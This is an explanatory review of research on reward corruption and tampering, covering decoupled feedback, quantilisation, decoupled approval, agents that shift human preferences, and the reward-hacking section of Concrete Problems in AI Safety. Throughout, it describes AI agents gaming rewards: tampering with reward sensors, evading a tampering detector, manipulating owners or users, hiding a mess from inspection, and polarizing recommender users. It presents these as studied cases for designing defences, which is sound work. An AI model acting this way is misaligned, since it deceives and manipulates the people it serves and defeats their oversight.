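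### Judging a state from somewhere else

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward signal there is corrupt, the agent can observe too high a reward and have no feedback from other states to check it against. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive feedback about another state's reward. For instance, the robot could be in the kitchen when someone tells it that standing in the shower is worthless.

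The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, a corrupt state can distort any judgement the agent receives while in that state.

| | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
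| Ordinary rewards | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the two sets of reports agree. They could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible, so they must be correct. With ordinary rewards, the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

Two viewpoints are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which was corrupt. The general theorem guarantees that an agent can learn every state's true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

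- The agent can receive a judgement of it in a safe state.
- The agent can receive judgements of it in more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If up to two states may be corrupt, five viewpoints include at least three accurate ones, while four could split evenly. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, its average regret falls towards zero.

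The theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't show that it is practical. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received every judgement in every state, which takes a finite but possibly enormous time. With ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

### Which kinds of feedback pass the test?

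Everitt and colleagues applied these conditions to four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the agent can learn about | Can it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only the state it is in | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Human actions, as in CIRL | Mostly states within a few steps | Often not, because there may be too few viewpoints |
| Stories, such as novels and news reports | Any state a story can describe, wherever the agent can hear one | Yes, with enough viewpoints |
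| Occasional careful human evaluation | Any state, while the agent is back in the laboratory | Yes, with one safe viewpoint |

They thought an agent using several kinds of feedback would probably be safest. People learn values through pleasure and pain, by watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

The favourable conclusions about stories and careful evaluation apply to errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those caused by a faulty sensor. If an evaluator misjudges showers, the robot will receive the same wrong evaluation in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it. Stories can also share a bias. Everitt and colleagues accepted that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

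### A CIRL robot that misreads a person

AI safety researchers disagreed about whether CIRL robots could have this problem. Some argued that a robot that uses human actions only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that such a robot is as vulnerable as a reward maximizer, because it observes only the person's actions and not the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which a CIRL robot fails. To put it in everyday terms, suppose a robot and a person can be in the garden or the garage. The robot can decide where they go next or let the person choose. In the garage, whenever the robot lets the person choose, it sees them point to the garage, and half the time they end up in the garden. There are two explanations:

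- The person prefers the garden and pointed to it, but the robot misread the gesture. Pointing to the garden works half the time.
- The person prefers the garage and pointed to it, and the robot read the gesture correctly. Pointing to the garage works half the time.

Both explanations predict everything the robot will ever see. In the garden, the person's gestures don't affect where the two of them go next, so the robot can't learn from those gestures which place the person prefers. If the robot thinks accurate perception is more likely than misreading, it will keep them both in the garage. If the person prefers the garden, the robot's regret is then as high as possible.

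The robot's hypotheses include the correct explanation, and its goal is to serve the person. It fails because all its evidence comes from the one place where it misreads people. This kind of failure requires a much more elaborate setup than the shower failure, so Everitt and colleagues suggested that CIRL robots might be less vulnerable than reward maximizers.

### Do language models use a trusted check?

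An agent may have the extra information it needs and still not use it properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with language models. In the game, one of two options earns a point and the other earns nothing, and a reporter announces each result. After four rounds, the reports may reverse. Either the options have swapped values or the reporter has started to lie, and the reports alone can't show which.

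Nik Khah then added one verified result from a later round, beside the reporter's statement about it. In this game, a reporter who starts lying never stops, so one comparison is enough to answer the question. The models had to answer with one letter, without writing out their reasoning.

Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, identified the lying reporter every time. But it also called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake 26% and 48% of the time. Irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered or which letter stood for "honest", affected the results. Only the 38% figure is reliable under the strictest reading of the rules Nik Khah set in advance. In the cases behind that figure, Qwen answered correctly every time when the prompt stated the answer outright.

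The models also often failed to use their correct judgments about the reporter. In a separate prompt, they had to choose between two new options based on the same reporter's announcements. Even when the Qwen models had correctly identified the reporter as a liar, they believed its announcement more than 80% of the time.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones that can reason before answering might do better. The theorem shows only that the information is enough for an agent that reasons correctly, so the experiment doesn't contradict it.

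### Choosing at random from good options

For agents that cannot cross-check their rewards, Everitt and colleagues recommended quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, then chooses one at random, rather than the one with the highest observed reward, and stays there. The household robot would find many ways to score well besides the shower, and would probably choose one of those.

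Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. Because high rewards are common by assumption, at least 32 states pass it. At most one of these is worthless, and the rest are really worth at least 0.968. The agent therefore expects a true reward of at least about 0.94 per step, which puts its regret at no more than about 0.06. In general, if at most q of N states are corrupt:

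- Regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

The bound weakens quickly as corruption spreads. If 10% of states may be corrupt, it is about 0.53.

A maximizer seeks out the states where corruption has inflated the reward, and randomness makes an agent less likely to end up in them. But acting at random some of the time isn't enough. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks random actions will usually end up in the shower. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two places, so it has an even chance of choosing the kitchen.

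Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Either one, two or four goal squares were really worth 0.9, and empty squares were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Softmax Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those it expects to be better. The average true rewards were:

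| Agent | One goal square | Two goal squares | Four goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilising agents usually did much better, but one unlucky choice could ruin a run, so their results varied widely. The results with one goal square are odd. No square was worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should have selected the same two squares. Choosing evenly between them would have earned about 0.45. The agent with the highest threshold earned 0.049, so it must have stayed mostly on the corrupt square.

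In most real tasks, an agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also defined a general version that chooses between policies that get their rewards from different states. Its guarantee is usually much weaker, and they called it unsuitable for practical use.

### A teacher who stays persuaded

These results depend on corruption being limited to a few states. That is plausible for a sensor that gives false readings only while the robot is in the shower. It is less plausible when the scores come from a person who has changed their mind, because that person keeps giving different scores wherever the robot is.

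Suppose the kitchen robot persuades its owner that dirty pans don't matter. The model can represent this only if the state of the world includes the owner's state of mind. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) does this for an automated personal assistant. It defines the assistant's true reward by what the user would ideally have wanted before any manipulation, and treats the difference between that and what the user reports as corruption.

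If the kitchen can be in 100 conditions and the owner is either persuaded or not, there are 200 states, and the scores may be false in all 100 where the owner is persuaded. The majority vote would then need more than 200 viewpoints, which is more than there are. The bound on the quantilising agent's regret would be about 0.91, which is almost no guarantee. These figures also depend on how finely the designers divide the owner's states of mind, so it is hard to give q a meaningful value for a person.

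The laboratory may not be a safe state either. If the persuaded owner evaluates the robot there, the robot gets the same false scores. Someone who had never met the robot could provide trustworthy scores, but only if the robot couldn't influence them too. The theorems also assume that the robot can reach every state from any other, but it can't return to the earlier states if the owner never changes back.

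Kumar and colleagues built temporary and permanent corruption into their simulation, which stores a reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The simulation resets only one of the blocks each time it records a new reward. Moving that block therefore falsifies one reward, while moving the other falsifies every later reward too.

The 2017 model assumes that each state's corruption function does not change. Everitt and colleagues left open what would happen if the agent's actions could change it.

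### Removing the reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shifted the focus from what an agent can learn to what it gains by interfering. Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent has a reason to influence something, such as its reward function, only if a path of arrows runs from its actions through that thing to the reward it is maximizing. If designers can remove every such path, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, however capable it becomes. A remaining path doesn't necessarily give the agent a reason to tamper.

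One way to remove the path is to have the agent judge future outcomes with its present reward function, as Dewey's agent did. In the example with rocks and diamonds, where the user can correct a function that wrongly favours rocks, what the agent does depends on how it plans:

- If it takes into account that the correction will change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- If it plans as though it will always follow its present function, it neither avoids the user nor alters the function. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

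The second design lets people correct the agent but gives it no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The design also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. Everitt and colleagues adopted Hibbard's remedy of rewarding the agent for what it believes about the diamonds instead of what it sees. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that it has found a diamond as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would interpret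 it as 10% confidence.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupled feedback to neural networks. A supervisor rates how good an action is overall, including its long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating and doesn't plan ahead itself. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

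Suppose the supervisor would rate washing the pans at 8 and tampering with the receiver at 1, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An ordinary agent asks about the action it has just taken, so it sees 8 for washing and 11 for tampering, and learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time sees an average of 13 when it asks about washing and 6 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so washing still leads by 7.

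The proof assumes that the supervisor's ratings are accurate before tampering and that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action.

Uesato and colleagues tested several agents in the simulated world with the blocks. The agents could collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the observed reward ever differed from the correct reward by more than 10 points.

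| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty when a detector finds tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
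| Agent with rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had not missed any tampering by an agent it was tested on beforehand. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval. Agents that didn't plan ahead had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The supervisor in these experiments was a program based on an agent trained with secure rewards, so its ratings were accurate and nobody could persuade it. The results are averages over two training runs of small game-playing agents and don't indicate how often today's language models tamper.

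Uesato and colleagues thought their assumption was too strong for many real situations. It fails when an action raises the supervisor's rating of that same action, as persuasion often does. Suppose the owner would rate washing the pans at 8 and hiding them at 2. While hiding the pans, the robot argues that a tidy kitchen is all that matters, which raises the owner's next rating of hiding to 10 but leaves washing at 8. If the robot hides the pans half the time, the owner's ratings of hiding average 6, so the robot still learns to wash. If it hides them more than 75% of the time, the average for hiding rises above 8, so training reinforces hiding.

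The researchers suspected that decoupling might still work if such actions were rare enough. In this example, it would work only if the owner soon returned to their old standards. If the owner stayed persuaded, they would answer every later question about hiding the pans with a 10, even if the robot had made its argument only once.

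## What if the AI can change what people want?

If the kitchen robot talks its owner out of caring about dirty pans, the owner's later feedback is sincere and the robot interprets it correctly. Designers then have to decide whether the owner's standard from before or after the change counts, and they can't settle that by gathering more evidence about the kitchen or the owner.

A CIRL robot can't represent the change because its θ is fixed. If it saw the persuaded owner ignoring dirty pans, it would have to treat this as evidence of what the owner had wanted all along.

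### One choice, three scores

As an invented example, suppose a video service can give a viewer either one new nature documentary a month or three new conspiracy videos. At first, the viewer values each documentary at 1 and each conspiracy video at 0. A month of conspiracy videos reverses these values. Over two months, the plans score as follows:

| Whose preferences count | One documentary a month | Three conspiracy videos a month |
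|---|---|---|
| The viewer's initial preferences | 2 | 0 |
| The viewer's final preferences | 2 | 6 |
| The viewer's preferences at each moment | 2 | 3 |

Scoring the AI by the viewer's final preferences rewards persuasion the most, because even the videos the viewer disliked at the time get full credit. Scoring each moment by the viewer's preferences at that moment counts the first month as a loss, so the AI gains from persuasion only if later months make up for it. Scoring by the viewer's initial preferences doesn't reward persuasion.

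Suppose a pupil likes comics, and one new comic comes out each month. A teacher could give the pupil the comics, or spend the first month teaching the pupil to enjoy novels, of which the library has three new ones a month. The numbers are the same as before, so the lessons are worth nothing by the pupil's initial preferences, and the teacher should give the pupil the comics. A rule that uses only initial preferences prevents the service from persuading the viewer, but it also forbids much of education.

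### Hibbard's present-day judges

Bill Hibbard once proposed an AI that would learn to recognize people's long-term life satisfaction and try to increase it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

His replacement, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012), uses two agents. The first observes people and builds a model of the world that includes each of them. It takes no actions, so separate software agents talk with people. The second agent acts in the world and uses the finished model to predict how people would rate each possible future.

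The obvious method is to simulate a future and ask the simulated people in it to rate their lives from 0 to 1. But the acting agent could then get higher ratings by changing the people who give them, so Hibbard has people as they are now do the rating. In the formulas below, u is the utility function of person d, z₀ is the present, z′ is a possible future, and h(z′) is the life d would have in that future:

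- Rating by the future person: u(z′)(h(z′))
- Rating by the present person: u(z₀)(h(z′))

The first bracket gives the time the values come from, and the second gives the life they judge. To calculate the second rating, the agent lets a simulation of the present person explore an interactive display of the future and then asks for a number, w. The model is probabilistic, so the agent averages over every way the interview, z″, might go:

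- u(z₀)(h(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z₀) × w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z₀)

Suppose brain surgery would make a person content with anything, so that afterward they would rate their life at 1. Today they rate that future at 0.1, and a future in which the agent simply helps them at 0.7. The first formula favours surgery and the second favours help.

The agent then averages the ratings of everyone alive when it starts, giving extra weight to improvements for people with low ratings. It gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because they aren't included in the average. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard also gives a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead. If the agent dropped them from the average instead, it would have a reason to kill dissatisfied people.

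The drawback is that present values would govern the future indefinitely. Hibbard thought later generations would consider this a catastrophe, and asked whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The agent must therefore relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, whether or not doing so scores well under its present utility function.

Relearning weakens the protection because, if the agent's actions happen to change what people want, the next update adopts the new values as the standard, even if nobody would have approved of them beforehand. An agent that planned for the updates would also have a reason to stop people's values from changing, because new values would give it new goals. Hibbard acknowledged that letting the utility function evolve could be risky, and he didn't claim to have proved that his agent would avoid all unintended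 behaviour.

The agent's behavior depends largely on what people today think of changes to their own values. If they dislike all such changes, the agent will try to prevent them, but if they don't mind, it has no reason to avoid causing them. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called this an interesting question and left it open.

### A model in which preferences change

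*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes changing preferences in its formal model. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. The paper's model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

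In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI adds up the evaluations he gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the AI does better by changing him.

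No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because designers must choose whose evaluation counts before anyone can say which policy is best. They compared eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing Bob, if there is time to make up for his initial dislike |
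| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Changing Bob, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaving Bob alone, but also keeping him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Following changes that would have happened anyway, but not helping the person improve on them |
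| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they change | Often nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Whatever that version prefers |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only policies that every version considers at least as good as inaction |

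The first three resemble existing practice. A recommender system designed to maximize total clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgments of finished answers is close to final reward. Learning a reward function in advance and then optimizing it is close to initial reward.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can still have a reason to change what people want, even though their later preferences don't count. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. The assistant makes him so anxious about dehydration that he raises his target to three, and he then drinks two. This meets his original goal, but Charlie is now anxious and still short of his new target. Hibbard's rule also evaluates future outcomes by present values,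 so it would permit this unless Charlie, looking ahead, objected to the anxiety.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its test, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, is that for every θ the person could reach:

- Expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Reminding Bob about his dentist's appointment might pass if both versions of him cared about their teeth. In the example as given, only inaction passes, because Bob in his natural state objects to every conspiracy theory. If nothing useful passes, the researchers suggest that designers reconsider whether to build the system.

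The comparison assumes that designers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. It also relies on very small examples, which are enough to prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Designers might instead try to remove the incentive by shortening the AI's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than before it, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its planning horizon is long enough. This is because a lasting gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss, as it does when an AI seizes control of its teacher.

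A short planning horizon gives an AI less reason to persuade people slowly, but it also makes the AI ignore harms that take time to appear. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. An AI that plans one step ahead will show it anyway, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Recommender systems

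Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, are the usual test case because they are rewarded for engagement and can affect what users like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's preference as an angle and started everyone near 130°. Users' preferences then drifted toward whatever the users expected the recommender to satisfy easily. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those angles.

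The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last set was a rough substitute for having no recommender. They also trained a recommender on all three scores at once, with equal weight. The average totals were:

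| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by moving users to one small range of preferences. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

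A company also couldn't safely let an untested recommender practise on real users. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict how preferences would change, using only records of what users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained on these predictions, again with all three scores, did nearly as well, with totals of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the simulated users followed simple rules, and the researchers had deliberately set up the simulation to reward recommenders for changing what users wanted.

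Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explained how a recommender can learn to change opinions it never observes. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics. The first is interested in politics, and the second has friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A correct causal model must therefore include users' hidden opinions. Recommended articles can also change those opinions, and so affect later clicks.

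In a simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, then showed them content that matched their new views. They concluded that existing remedies for reward tampering don't prevent this. The recommender doesn't need to alter its reward function or fake clicks, because the users really do want to click.

Experiments on real platforms give mixed results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that randomly assigned active users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because users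 had started following conservative activists and kept seeing their posts. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization (dislike of political opponents).

On Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, changing the feed didn't change polarized attitudes in the way researchers had predicted. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports this for two experiments, one that showed users less from politically like-minded sources and one that showed them fewer reshared posts. The effect may depend on what kind of content is changed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites experiments in which showing people more posts that expressed hostility to opponents or to democracy increased affective polarization, and showing them fewer reduced it.

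These experiments show that a feed can sometimes change opinions, but not that an algorithm has learned to change them because doing so increases engagement, as the simulated recommenders did. The shift on X, for instance, could be a side effect of showing people posts they were likely to click on.

### Can a neutral standard separate manipulation from teaching?

Some influence is deliberate and well meant. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users to test five ways of reordering their feeds, four of which were designed to reduce polarization. Many people would approve of that aim, but someone who thinks their opponents deserve hostility might call it manipulation.

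Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics can't settle such disagreements. They describe Diana, who is tired and on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other AI to leave Bob alone, but a general rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

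One reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Diana may have asked for the trainer, understand what it is doing and be able to turn it off, while Bob may have changed his mind because of lies in the videos. A rule that considered how a change happened could treat them differently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgments change over time, supports this approach. An AI should probably follow someone's later judgment if it results from careful thought, but the earlier judgment may be the better guide if they considered the information more carefully the first time. Designers therefore need to know what caused the change, and according to the paper, they still lack good methods for finding out.

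Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. But they doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact, and someone would still have to decide which facts make influence legitimate. Other proposed standards also involve a choice. One is how people would have changed without the AI, but this favours whatever else would have influenced them, including advertisers and bad friends. Another is what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, but this requires designers to predict the views of a person who doesn't exist.

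More recent work questions whether people have an original set of preferences to protect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI. Measuring how well an AI satisfies people's preferences therefore can't show whether it has respected their choices or shaped what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where an AI that closely follows today's values may interfere with how a society adapts to new conditions.

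Even without a neutral standard, some cases are clearer than others. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing selves. A teacher can know that lying to a pupil is wrong without knowing which changes in the pupil's taste count as improvements. Rules against lies and threats would exclude many of the methods an AI might use.

They would not settle a case that the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could give him the encouragement he needs without deceiving him. But once he is a poet, he will hate it and wish the assistant had left him alone.

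## How did the argument enter mainstream machine learning?

The argument entered mainstream machine learning in June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, presented it as one example of a broader problem called reward hacking. The paper grouped an AI's control of its human teachers with software bugs and badly chosen performance measures. This made the problem easier to study, but manipulation became a much smaller part of the problem than it had been in the early theory.

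### Five problems for engineers

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote for people who build machine-learning systems. Public discussion at the time often concerned superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, as in Bostrom's book. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss the risks productively without such extreme cases, and that relying on them could lead to vague speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers didn't intend, and chose problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

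The five problems are harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (learning when people can rarely check the work), dangerous exploration, and failure in conditions unlike those in training. Side effects and reward hacking come from writing down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when designers have the right objective but can't evaluate it often. The last two can cause accidents even if the objective is right. The paper illustrates all five with an office-cleaning robot, which might, for example, knock over a vase to clean faster or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet as an experiment.

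### Six sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an objective has an easy solution that earns a high score but defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues described it as a generalization of wireheading and listed six sources:

- Partially observed goals. Designers want a clean office, but the robot sees only part of it, so they reward it for seeing no messes. It can earn this reward by closing its eyes.
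- Complicated systems. Larger programs have more bugs. It is possible to run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario World, so an agent could in principle give itself points that way.
- Abstract rewards. Designers may need a neural network to judge whether the agent has met a complex goal. Certain unusual inputs fool such networks, and an agent might find one that earns a very high score.
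- Goodhart's law. A measure that usually tracks success can stop doing so once it becomes the target. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. A brief burst of clicks can then make one advert permanently dominant.
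- Environmental embedding. Some physical device has to calculate the reward, and an agent may be able to interfere with it. An agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score.

Amodei and colleagues discussed the human teacher under the last of these. They wrote that tampering is especially worrying when the reward depends on a person, because the agent then has an "incentive to coerce or harm them", and that this kind of reward hacking seems particularly difficult to avoid. They gave no example of coercion and cited no source for the sentence about it, although the sentence before it cites work on wireheading by Dewey, Ring and Orseau, Everitt and Hutter, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and Roman Yampolskiy.

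Coercion and harm are the most forceful ways to control a teacher, and the paper describes milder ones elsewhere. The office robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new types of mess, much as Armstrong's agent avoids a programmer whose answer it can predict. The robot might also mislead people about what it had done by hiding a mess under a rug. The paper has no example of an AI that changes what people want.

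### Where the remedies came from

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten preliminary remedies, three of which closely resemble ideas from the earlier theory.

Model lookahead rewards an agent for the future states it plans to reach, instead of its current state. This lets designers penalize an agent for planning to replace its reward function. Once the agent has replaced it, they can no longer use the original function to punish the agent. The paper credits similar ideas to Hibbard's work on utility functions over a model of the world and to Everitt and colleagues' study of self-modification.

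Variable indifference would make an agent maximize reward without trying to influence certain parts of the world. The paper's examples of those parts are the reward function and human behaviour, so this is the remedy most directly aimed at manipulation. It has the same purpose as Armstrong's utility indifference, though the paper does not cite him there. The paper offers no formula, but it warns that designers would have to pick out the things they care about rather than an imperfect measure of them.

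Reward pretraining means fitting a fixed reward function before the agent starts to act. The agent then cannot change the function, but neither can its teachers, a trade-off that Armstrong and his co-authors later described.

Six of the other remedies come mostly from machine learning and software engineering:

| Remedy | How it would work | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | A second agent searches for situations that the first one rates highly and people rate low | The second agent must be the more powerful of the two |
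| Careful engineering | Designers test the code, prove parts of it correct and isolate the agent from its reward signal | Some bugs will remain |
| Reward capping | Designers limit how much reward the agent can get | The robot can still close its eyes |
| Counterexample resistance | Designers make learned reward functions harder to fool with unusual inputs | It addresses only some kinds of hacking |
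| Multiple rewards | Designers combine several measures of the same goal | One trick may affect all of them |
| Trip wires | Designers plant weaknesses and stop an agent that exploits them | A capable agent may recognize the trap and misbehave less obviously |

Most of these remedies are poorly suited to protecting a person. Adding a second judge may not help, for instance, because two owners who look at the same bare worktop will both miss the pans in the cupboard. The tenth remedy, adversarial blinding, would prevent an agent from understanding how its reward arises. But a kitchen robot that can't understand its owner's reactions will have trouble learning what the owner wants.

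Readers could miss part of the earlier argument because of how the paper cites it. The section on reward hacking cites Dewey, Hibbard, Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter. Armstrong's papers on utility indifference and motivated value selection appear only near the end, in a paragraph on the "Futurist Community" that also describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical. None of the ten remedies corresponds to his conservation of expected ethics.

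### Scalable oversight

People often can't judge an agent's work as carefully as they would like. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an objective based on how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. These signals make reward hacking easier because they don't reflect some problems that a thorough check would catch.

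"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying the problem of limited human oversight as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but researchers judge it by its true reward on all of them. It therefore has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. In one version, the agent can choose when to ask for the true reward.

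Suppose the kitchen robot's owner glances at the worktop every evening but opens the cupboards on only one evening in ten. Washed pans get a 9 either way. Dirty pans hidden in the cupboards get a 10 from a glance and a 2 from an inspection. A robot that maximizes the glance score will hide the pans. A robot that maximizes the score an inspection would give, even on evenings without one, can use the glances only as evidence of that score. If it tries each method on 50 evenings, it can expect about five inspections of each, which is enough to learn that washing is better.

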